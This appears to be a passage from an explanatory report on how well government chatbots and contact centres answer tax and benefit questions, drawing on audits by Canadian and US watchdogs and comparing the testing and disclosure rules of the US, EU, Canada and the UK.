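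Publishing a test question also makes it unsuitable for retesting, because the operator can correct that one answer without fixing the underlying fault. New York's officials had the reporters' whole story, yet readers who asked their own questions after it appeared still got bad answers. A fair retest therefore has to cover the same rules with questions the operator hasn't seen, each asked several times.

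## What official auditors found

Government auditors can test a public tool as a journalist can, but they can also demand call recordings, internal scores and contracts. The most useful audit for judging official assistants is mainly about people who answer telephones.

### Test calls to Canada's tax agency

Between February and May 2025, Canadian auditors made 167 calls to the Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres. They asked up to five general questions about individual taxes, benefits or business taxes, and judged the accuracy and completeness of the replies separately. Canada's auditor general, Karen Hogan, published the results that October in *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025).

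The auditors also graded 153 of the agency's own call recordings, 51 from each subject area. Most of these callers asked about their own account, such as an error code at login or the progress of a child benefit application. Each cell in the table shows the share of answers that were accurate, followed by the share that were complete.

| Subject | Auditors' calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, caller's own account |
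|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% / 17% | 50% / 38% | 93% / 86% |
| Benefits | 56% / 33% | 89% / 89% | 98% / 90% |
| Business taxes | 54% / 31% | 80% / 80% | 71% / 61% |

The 17% figure that made headlines describes answers to the auditors' questions, not the public's. This is easy to miss in coverage such as CFJC Today's, which reported that agents gave an accurate response to fewer than one in five callers about personal income taxes. The percentages for the recordings match 51 calls on each topic: 8 general and 43 account calls on individual taxes, 9 and 42 on benefits, and 10 and 41 on business taxes. If those are the real numbers, agents answered accurately in 44 of the 51 recorded calls about individual taxes (86%) and in 130 of all 153 (85%).

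But many of those callers only wanted help getting into an online account. A chatbot that explains the rules does the same job as an agent who answers general questions, and there is little evidence on those questions. The 50% for individual taxes is probably 4 calls out of 8, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 78%. Chance may explain part of the gap between 50% and 17%, or the auditors may have asked harder questions than the public does. Their report doesn't include the questions, the marking rules or the number of answers behind each percentage.

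The auditors' calls also show that people, like chatbots, give incomplete answers. Of the answers about benefits, 56% were accurate but only 33% were complete. If every complete answer was also accurate, about four in ten of the accurate answers lacked something the caller needed. The proportion was about the same for business taxes.

### How the agency marked its own calls

The agency had reported accuracy and quality rates above 87% since 2019. To check those rates, the auditors reviewed 51 of its quality evaluations, in which staff listen to a recorded call and score the agent. The published percentages match a split of 31 evaluations on individual taxes, 10 on benefits and 10 on business taxes. Assuming that split, the agency's evaluators had passed 45 of the 51 calls as accurate and complete, while the auditors found 43 accurate but only 34 complete.

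The evaluators were therefore fairly good at judging accuracy, but they passed at least 11 calls in which the caller got an incomplete answer. The sample is small, but it is a reason to be cautious about the scores governments publish for their assistants, most of which come from officials grading their own tools. If those officials miss omissions as often as the Canadian evaluators did, an assistant with a published accuracy of 90% could still give many incomplete answers.

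In one of the calls, the evaluator assessed only one answer and passed the call, although the agent's other answers were wrong. The auditors also found that when an evaluator identified a wrong answer, the agency did not correct it with the caller.

Agents had little incentive to be thorough. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of their performance score, while call length and keeping to schedule made up 45%. The agency reported more than 130,000 hours of quality evaluation in 2024–25, which led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. It accepted the auditors' recommendation to give accuracy and completeness more weight and promised to finish reviewing its evaluation system by September 2026. It had already cut monthly evaluations from eight to five per agent to save money.

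### Six questions for Charlie

The auditors also asked Charlie, the agency's chatbot, and other AI tools publicly available online six tax questions, two from each subject area. Charlie, which gave scripted answers at the time, got two right, while the other tools, which the auditors don't name, got five right.

With only six questions, the 95% range for Charlie's true accuracy runs from about 10% to 70%, and the range for the other tools from about 44% to 97% (using the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples). The ranges overlap, so the test doesn't firmly establish that the other tools were better. If the other tools also correctly answered the two questions Charlie got right, the results differed on three questions. Even if Charlie and the other tools were equally accurate, all three differences would favour the same side one time in four (2 × 0.5³).

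The test is better evidence about whether Charlie was good enough. A chatbot that is 90% accurate would get two or fewer out of six questions right only about once in 800 tests, so the older Charlie was almost certainly well below that level on the kind of question the auditors asked. The test is much weaker evidence about the other tools, since one that was right only half the time would still get at least five out of six about 11% of the time.

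A larger test would have taken little extra time, because testers don't have to wait on hold for a chatbot. With 30 questions and the same proportions, Charlie would have got 10 right and the others 25. The ranges would then be about 19% to 51% and 66% to 93%, and would no longer overlap.

At a parliamentary hearing, the MP Anthony Housefather told Hogan he found nothing in her recommendations about changing the chatbot, according to openparliament.ca. She replied that the recommendation focused on improving accuracy, but its text covers only the agents' evaluations and training. The agency was already testing a generative version of Charlie, so the auditors' result applies to a version that was due to be replaced.

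### Comparing a tool with a perfect answer, a web page or an adviser

Charlie's score of two out of six is very poor compared with a perfect score, but less so compared with agents, who were right 17% of the time on individual taxes. The fair comparison depends on what the tester wants to decide.

It is right to judge an AI tool against perfect answers when looking for faults and warning users, because someone who underpays tax owes the same amount whether or not a human adviser would have made the same mistake. But few people have access to perfect answers, so an agency that delays a tool until it is perfect may leave them relying on something worse than the tool.

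The published page is the fairer comparison for people who would otherwise look up the rule themselves. The CIVI volunteers got 92.7% of questions right using the published page, and few assistants match that. This comparison shows whether a tool adds errors, but not whether the page itself has errors or gaps.

For people who would otherwise phone, the comparison has to include the chance of reaching an agent. The Canadian agency received 32.2 million calls in 2024–25, and agents answered 10.4 million. The agency sent another 8.6 million to automated services without offering an agent. Callers who reached an agent waited 31 minutes on average, and the auditors' own calls lasted 50 minutes from start to finish.

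Agents answered 31% of calls about individual taxes. If 17% to 50% of their answers to general questions were accurate, about 5 to 16 of every 100 calls with such a question ended with an accurate answer from an agent. The share of people who eventually got an accurate answer was higher, because many callers try again and some find what they need in the automated menus.

The comparison is weak because almost any chatbot would look good next to the phone agents' results in the 2025 test. An agency could justify a poor tool by pointing to a phone line it has neglected. The Anchor, a local news site, reports that a 2017 audit found agents wrong almost 30% of the time, far less often than in 2025. If the two sets of questions were similar, the phone service could be much better, and the money for a chatbot might do more good if spent on it.

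Even if a chatbot and a human adviser were equally accurate, their mistakes would have different consequences. Advisers make different mistakes from one another, so someone who calls twice may discover that one answer was wrong. A scripted chatbot repeats the same mistake to everyone until somebody corrects it, but the correction then helps every later user. A person misled by an official may also have a stronger legal claim than one misled by software.

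The best test would put the same questions to the tool, the phone line and people reading the website, and mark all the answers by the same rules. The Canadian auditors came close, but they don't say whether the six questions for Charlie were among those they asked by phone.

### The IRS's collection chatbot

The US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audited the IRS's chat tools for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. The tools are a scripted chatbot and a live chat with staff, which users reach through the chatbot. TIGTA published the results in June 2026 in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*.

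The auditors tested the chatbot in March 2025. They first followed 206 paths through its menus, from the opening options to the survey at the end, and judged that 29 of the responses (14%) needed improvement. Some contained broken links, and one linked to a form without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors then typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 of them (83%), the chatbot didn't recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced programming code. The Spanish version had no search box.

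In TIGTA's examples, the chatbot failed to understand the user or left out a step, so these figures aren't rates of false answers. The difference between 14% and 83% suggests that people who kept to the menus did much better than those who typed their own words, but the auditors chose the terms, and users may type easier ones.

The method also suits scripted tools better than generative ones. An auditor can follow each path in a script, and a path that works will keep working unless somebody changes it. A language model has no fixed paths, so auditors would have to sample questions instead.

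TIGTA also found that the IRS had never assessed how effective or accurate its chat tools were, yet the agency made the live chat permanent in June 2025. IRS officials had credited the chatbots with reducing phone calls but had no analysis to support this.

The IRS also had no process for checking that its usage data were accurate and complete. One report showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows only three. For 2023 and 2024, the reports contained 613,056 chats but 635,684 codes for how a chat ended. By those codes, 54% of chats ended without a resolution, but the data are too unreliable to establish the true share or the reasons.

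At the end of a session, the chatbot asks users two questions about whether the information was useful and thanks them for helping to improve the service. IRS officials told the auditors that they don't collect or review the responses.

TIGTA made nine recommendations:

- Four concern data and measurement, including a process to validate the data and standards for judging whether the tools work.
- Two concern surveys of users.
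- Two concern the supervision of staff on live chat.
- One asks the IRS to fix the chatbot's links and responses, teach it more terms and add a search box in Spanish.

The IRS agreed with all nine recommendations and said it had already acted on four, for example by fixing the broken links and insufficient responses and asking its supplier to add the Spanish search. Some of its other replies commit it to very little. It plans to "identify options" for validating the data and then make recommendations. None of the nine explicitly requires regular tests of whether the chatbot's answers are correct, although the new standards could include them.

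### Fewer people to check the IRS's AI

The audit left out the IRS's voice bots, which answer taxpayers by phone. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) covers them in a review of all the IRS's AI, but that review deals with staff, records and management and doesn't test the bots' answers.

As taxpayers used the bots more, the IRS was losing the people who oversee its AI. Its AI governance team lost more than three quarters of its staff and contractors in 2025. The research unit that supports AI across the agency lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time. The IRS also had a hiring freeze and no plan for replacing the missing skills.

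One result was that the governance team stopped reviewing the quality of the AI inventory, the agency's list of its AI projects. GAO found that 62 entries each had at least one fault. More than a quarter of the projects had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth of the entries didn't give the project's status or stage of development. Some AI tools were missing from the inventory, but the examples given were tools for identity checks and criminal investigations, not for answering taxpayers' questions.

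The gaps in the inventory matter because an agency that doesn't record what a tool is supposed to achieve will struggle to tell whether it works, and few people are left to find out. The gaps aren't evidence that the bots give bad answers. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include a plan for AI staffing and a proper quality check of the inventory.

### Social Security's phone bot

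The Social Security Administration (SSA) now automates a much larger share of its phone service. An AI chatbot on its national phone line answers 74 frequently asked questions. Automated services handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 fiscal year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025).

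Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for an audit of the Social Security Administration's wait times and other phone statistics. The inspector general recalculated the published figures, found them accurate and concluded that service had improved. The agency announced the result in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025).

The Social Security Administration (SSA) reported an average speed of answer of seven minutes in September 2025. This figure was accurate but could mislead, because it counts callers who accept a callback when first offered one as having waited zero minutes. Callers who stayed on the line until an employee answered waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about an hour. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reported this gap.

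The number of callers "served" has a similar problem. It rose by 65% in a year to 68 million, but about half of those callers dealt only with automated services. If the figures for both years are right, automation accounts for the whole increase, and the number of people served by employees fell from roughly 38 million to about 33 million. The inspector general didn't check the 2024 figures. The true increase was also smaller than reported, because for part of 2025 the agency counted automated responses instead of calls.

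Nobody knows how many of the automated calls ended with a correct answer. The inspector general didn't audit the new phone platform or test what the chatbot tells people. The agency offers its post-call survey only to people who spoke to an employee, so the 87% who said the first contact resolved their issue don't include anyone who got only automated service. The agency says it reviews transcripts of automated calls, and the inspector general could have checked a sample of them for accuracy.

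The best available evidence on the Social Security phone bot's answers comes from outside government. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, published by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, describes about 25 test calls. On some, the bot couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others, it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, which has different eligibility rules. When a caller asked how to estimate her benefit, the bot recited a general message about the website and mentioned estimates only after she repeated the question. An official audit of the same phone line didn't look for these faults. AARP calls its results unscientific, and a legal aid lawyer it interviewed said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

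An earlier audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Administration of the Next Generation Telephony Project Contract* (2025), describes how the agency launched its previous phone system, built by Verizon, despite knowing it was faulty. Tests before launch confirmed problems that the agency had raised early in the design, but it went ahead because the temporary system in use was unstable. The contract set few quality standards for the design and launch phases, and once the agency had started using the system, it had lost its leverage to make Verizon fix it. The agency abandoned the system after about ten months, having paid more than $160 million.

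That audit didn't cover a chatbot's answers, but its lesson also applies to chatbots. A contract for an official assistant could set minimum scores for accuracy and completeness on questions the supplier hasn't seen, and let the buyer withhold payment until the tool reaches them.

### Access to records, and the missing measure of harm

Auditors can find some problems that outsiders can't because they have access to records and officials. They needed the recordings to discover that the Canadian agency's evaluators were passing incomplete answers, and they needed to question IRS officials to learn that nobody read the survey responses. Agencies also have to reply to an audit in public. New York City could leave its chatbot running after the press exposed it, but the IRS had to respond to each recommendation, and a later audit can check whether it did what it promised.

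Audits are slow, though. The auditors tested the IRS chatbot more than three years after it launched and published the results 15 months later. A generative assistant may have changed models several times by then. But auditors have begun to examine generative tools. Ontario's auditor found that AI note-taking systems for doctors recorded prescriptions wrongly and missed key details about patients' mental health, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*.

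None of the audits of the Canadian agency, the IRS chat tools or the Social Security phone line measured whether anyone lost money or a right because of a wrong answer. Complaints can't fill this gap. The Canadian agency received 4,104 complaints about its contact centres in 2024–25. If 15% of the 10.4 million calls that agents answered included an inaccurate answer, as in the recorded sample, that would be about 1.56 million calls. Even if every complaint had been about a wrong answer, only about one in 380 of those calls would have led to a complaint.

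Auditors could measure the harm from wrong answers directly, because when a caller asks about their own account, the agency knows who they are and often has a recording. Auditors could take a few hundred callers who got a wrong answer and a similar group who got a right one, and compare their penalties, repayments and benefit claims a year later. To find people who were wrongly told not to claim, they could look for callers whose tax records suggest they qualified but who never applied. This would be harder for a chatbot with anonymous users, who would have to agree to let the agency link their conversations to their records.

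## Rules on testing and disclosure before launch

Governments have rules on how their own agencies must test AI and what they must disclose about it. Most of these rules are aimed at systems that help officials make decisions, such as who gets a benefit, so the strictest requirements often don't apply to tools that only give information. Yet a wrong answer can harm someone as much as a wrong decision. The table compares a memorandum from the US budget office, the EU's AI Act, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

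| | Is an information tool covered? | Testing before launch | Who sees the results | Who can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Only if the agency classes it as high-impact | Tests and an impact assessment, with no minimum score | The agency, and the budget office on request | The agency |
| EU | Users must know it is AI, but the high-risk duties probably don't apply | For high-risk systems, tests and an impact assessment | The regulator sees the impact assessment | The agency, though a regulator can order a withdrawal |
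| Canada | Probably not | For decision systems, tests and an impact assessment | The public sees the impact assessment | The department, with more senior approval for riskier systems |
| UK | Yes | None required, but the agency describes its tests | The public sees the description | Nobody, under this standard |

### A benefits chatbot under the American memorandum

Russell Vought, director of the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 (Vought, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*). It binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't cover a city tool like MyCity or a company's chatbot. It also gives the public no rights, so a person who gets a wrong answer can't use it to sue an agency for skipping a test. The memorandum still appears to be in force, since the Social Security Administration cites it as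 the basis for its AI strategy on the web page *Super intelligence at Social Security*.

The strict requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI. If a US federal agency ran the Heating Grant and offered a chatbot about it, the agency would have to settle three points to decide whether the chatbot is high-impact.

1. **Is it AI?** The definition excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on rules written by people. The IRS collection chatbot gives preprogrammed responses, according to TIGTA, so it may fall outside the memorandum altogether. A generative assistant is clearly covered.
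2. **Is its output "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect?** The tenant may well decide not to apply because of the answer. But the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact refers to an "agency decision or action", and here the agency has made no decision.
3. **Is it on that list?** One entry covers the "ability to apply for" critical federal benefits. A wrong "no" discourages the tenant from applying, but it doesn't prevent her.

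The wording favours the narrow reading, under which the chatbot isn't high-impact. A broader reading has some support, since Vought lists misleading output as a source of risk and recognises that AI can create risk when it "merely informs" a decision. At least one agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), has classed a public chatbot as high-impact, Military Times reports. That chatbot, on VA.gov, also helps veterans complete tasks, which may have influenced the choice. Under the Biden administration's earlier labels, a federal vaccination centre classed its chatbots as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, according to the inventory entry *NCIRD SmartFind ChatBots*.

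If the agency did class its chatbot as high-impact, it would have to:

- test it before launch in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
- write an impact assessment that compares the tool with the existing process and covers its data, costs and possible harms
- monitor it after launch, including for changes to the system
- train the staff who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
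- offer human review and a chance to appeal to people affected by "AI-enabled decisions", where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model may test it by asking questions and studying the answers, as journalists do. The memorandum sets no minimum score and doesn't require agencies to measure completeness or publish the test results. An agency could therefore comply by testing only for false statements, which would miss the omission in the tenant's case. The appeal wouldn't help her either, because she never applied and so has no decision to challenge.

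Someone in the agency who didn't work on the tool reviews the impact assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. No outside body has to approve the launch. If a high-impact tool doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it. But its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

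Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. People should be able to opt in or out where possible. The exemption is a sensible way to let an agency learn from real questions, but the memorandum doesn't define "limited". The IRS treated its live chat, which is staffed by people, as a pilot from November 2017 to June 2025.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they met the requirements. The Social Security Administration introduced its phone chatbot in April 2025, the month Vought issued the memorandum. Senators complained in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee that the agency had reportedly done only limited pilot testing and had not consulted key stakeholders. Even if the agency had classed the chatbot as high-impact, it would have had a year to document the required tests.

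### How agencies classed their own tools

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI, which show how they apply the definition. The 2025 inventories list 3,611 systems, of which agencies classed 445 (12%) as high-impact. Another 110 were of a kind presumed to be high-impact, but agencies decided they weren't. Government Executive (2026) reports that chatbots were common in both high- and low-impact programmes. The next table uses counts from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* for departments that run major benefits or collect tax. It covers all their AI, including systems unrelated to answering questions from the public.

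| Department or agency | AI systems reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Treasury, which includes the IRS | 129 | 4 | 3% |
| Agriculture, which oversees SNAP | 162 | 4 | 2% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | Under 1% |

Some of this variation must reflect different uses of AI, but agencies also seem to read the definition differently. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) describes 46 systems that the Department of Homeland Security exempted, mostly because they only support decisions. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who studied the inventories, called the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow". The article also reports that some agencies removed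 the high-impact label from systems around the April 2026 deadline.

The Department of Veterans Affairs applies the "high-impact" label more than any other agency, but not to every chatbot. It had not applied the label to the general AI chat tools its staff use in clinical work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). The label would have required testing before deployment and human oversight, as the department's inspector general noted in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, 2026). A department official had earlier said that clinicians use AI only as a support tool. An agency could defend a benefits chatbot in much the same way, by pointing out that officials still decide every claim.

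The inventories also contain little information about testing. By AI Analytics' count, agencies reported completed pre-deployment tests for 45 of the 445 high-impact systems and tests in progress for 82. They gave no information for the other 318, or about seven in ten systems. AI Analytics describes this as seven in ten agencies, but its table counts systems, and two departments account for 329 of the 445. A blank doesn't mean that an agency skipped the tests, since some of the systems may not have been close to launch.

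According to GAO, 65 of the 126 AI projects in the IRS's internal inventory in June 2025 were not made public because they were too sensitive or were exempt as research. Disclosure can also come late. A critic quoted by FedScoop noted that a high-impact tool for immigration interviews had been in use for a year before it appeared in the public inventory. The General Services Administration (GSA) lists planned AI for its public contact centre, which answers more than 2 million enquiries a year about government programmes and services, but the table on its website doesn't show whether any tool is high-impact. The 2025 inventories came out before the launch of America.gov, the government's most prominent assistant, so they don't show how the government classes it.

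### Informing and deciding in EU and Canadian law

Annex III of the EU's AI Act (2024) lists high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An assistant that only explains published rules probably falls outside this category, because no authority relies on its answers to decide a claim.

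The Act is less clear about an assistant that asks for a user's income and her children's ages and then tells her whether she qualifies for a benefit. It classifies a system by its intended purpose, which includes the uses described in the provider's instructions and marketing. An agency's chatbot is therefore more likely to count as high-risk if the agency advertises it as an eligibility checker than if it offers it as a guide to a website. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and an assistant that assesses someone's finances might do that.

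The duties for high-risk systems would fill several gaps in the published evidence on official assistants. A provider must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. GDS, by contrast, hasn't said what score GOV.UK Chat had to reach. Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out who might be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. The body sends the results to the national regulator, which can order changes or a withdrawal, but a benefits system doesn't need the regulator's approval before launch.

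EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III. Since August 2026, a lighter duty in Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty covers both official assistants and commercial chatbots, but such a notice does not show how often the tool is wrong.

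Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is similarly limited to systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before using one, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels, and publish the result. The department must also test for bias and other unintended effects. Systems at higher levels need more review and more human involvement.

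Charlie explains tax rules and doesn't decide what anyone owes, so the directive probably doesn't apply to it. The revenue agency itself set the 70% accuracy threshold that once applied to Charlie. The directive could apply if the agency connected Charlie to taxpayers' accounts and let it act for them. According to TIGTA, the IRS already has a voice bot that lets taxpayers set up payment plans after verifying their identity. A tool can go from giving information to making decisions when it gains a single new function, so its operator would need to reconsider its legal status with each addition.

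### What GOV.UK Chat's record discloses

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard explicitly covers information tools. DSIT's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives the example of a council chatbot that answers people's queries and directs them to the right web page. According to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, central government departments must publish a record for each tool within the standard's scope, while other public bodies are only encouraged to do so.

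GOV.UK Chat's record, which DSIT published in October 2025, describes in detail how the tool works, including the supplier, the exact model and the job title of the official responsible. It also lists a data protection assessment and two security reviews, all completed the month before. It gives much less information about how well the tool works. The performance section describes automated and manual tests of accuracy and completeness but gives no scores. Like GDS's other accounts, the record does not name the industry standards used for comparison, and GDS has not published the test questions.

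The appeals field reads, "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool." That is true of the government's decisions, but it leaves out the user's decision whether to claim, the decision a wrong answer is most likely to affect.

The record was also out of date. In June 2026, after the official launch, it still described a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, who would then lose access. Anyone who relied on it would have thought the tool was no longer available. The standard works well for showing that a tool exists and who is responsible for it, but the public didn't get the accuracy figure through it. GDS published that figure separately in March 2026.

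The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, is guidance for civil servants that sets out ten principles and covers how to test and manage AI. It doesn't set a score that an assistant must reach before launch.

### What outside groups propose

American civil-liberties groups want federal agencies to better justify how they classify AI systems. In FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects that the explanation for exempting a system is "only two sentences long". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union adds that outsiders can't check the agencies' reasoning. The Federation of American Scientists argues that leaving so much to each agency makes it harder to apply the rules consistently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* calls for better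 inventories.

If the definition excludes a benefits chatbot, better explanations wouldn't bring it under the rules. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is "part of the decision-making process". This would cover more of the tools officials use, but perhaps not those that only the public consults. To cover those, a definition would have to include people's own decisions about whether to claim, pay or appeal. Reformers have also concentrated on official decisions. For example, the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) deals with AI in deciding disability claims.

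Other proposals concern testing after launch. Chris Macinkowicz of the Veterans of Foreign Wars told Military Times that Veterans Affairs should check that its AI is still accurate after a month, six months and a year. Officials from the audit office GAO said in the same article that agencies should track error rates and set thresholds for correcting or retiring a system. Repeat tests are worthwhile because one model's error rate on the invented spacecraft law changed within a month, even though the model's name stayed the same.

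Some outside testers already publish what they would like governments to publish. The Open Data Institute released thousands of its questions on British government guidance and kept others private, and Vals AI breaks down its SNAP results by topic. An agency could likewise publish some of its questions, keep the rest private, and report results by topic. The private questions would help it check, as Vought encourages, that a supplier hasn't tuned its system to the test.

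The EU already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the regulator. A similar rule for official assistants could require an agency to publish each serious wrong answer it finds, correct it and try to reach the people who received it. The last step would be new for the Canada Revenue Agency, which didn't follow up with callers it had misinformed.

People also need a way to reach a human, as ACUS, the federal advisory body, recommends. The cost of providing one would depend largely on whether agencies keep their staff. Jack Smalligan of the Urban Institute, a research organisation, told AARP that the Social Security Administration should use AI to improve its service and "not reduce staff", given how much the agency is struggling.

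People seeking redress for a wrong answer need evidence of what the tool answered. GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for 12 months, according to DSIT, so the government could confirm a user's account of a conversation. But people often discover a wrong answer late. The woman in Schweiker v. Hansen learned of her mistake about 11 months after her conversation, and a GOV.UK Chat user who took slightly longer would find the record gone. In *About GOV.UK Chat*, the government also recommends that users clear their chats before starting a new topic to get more accurate answers, but users who do this lose access to their earlier answers. An agency could avoid both problems by offering a dated copy of each conversation, as ACUS recommends, and keeping its own records for at least as long as a claim can be backdated.

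### The case against heavier rules

The argument against heavy rules is that they protect people from a new tool's mistakes but leave them with worse alternatives. Someone who can't use an official assistant may wait on hold, misread a web page or ask a commercial chatbot that the government's rules don't cover. Vought accepts part of this argument. He wants agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", and he requires impact assessments to consider the effects of not using AI as well as using it.

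A rough calculation shows how much harm a delay could do. Suppose that without an official assistant, 60 in 100 people find a full and correct answer. By the formula given earlier for GOV.UK Chat, a similar tool would raise that to about 86, so during each month of delay, 26 fewer people in 100 would find one. If an extra month of testing permanently raised the 86 to 88, the tool would have to run for 13 months to make up for the delay. For easier questions, where 85 in 100 people would succeed without the tool, it would take only about two months.

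The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, which favours an early launch. A month of testing could be worth much more than two points if it removed a few errors that would each cost someone a year's benefit. The calculation also assumes that the tool works about as well as GOV.UK Chat. Nobody has shown that MyCity did, and a rule delaying its launch until it stopped advising businesses to break the law would have done little harm.

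The objection applies mainly to rules that delay a launch, such as approval by an outside regulator. An agency that had already tested its tool, as GDS had, would need little extra time to publish the scores by topic, the number of questions and the pass mark. Full impact assessments would be harder for small agencies and for those that had lost the staff to write them, as the IRS had. A lighter rule for these agencies could vary by subject, with few requirements for questions about opening hours and strict tests for questions where a missed condition can leave someone without a benefit or with a large debt.
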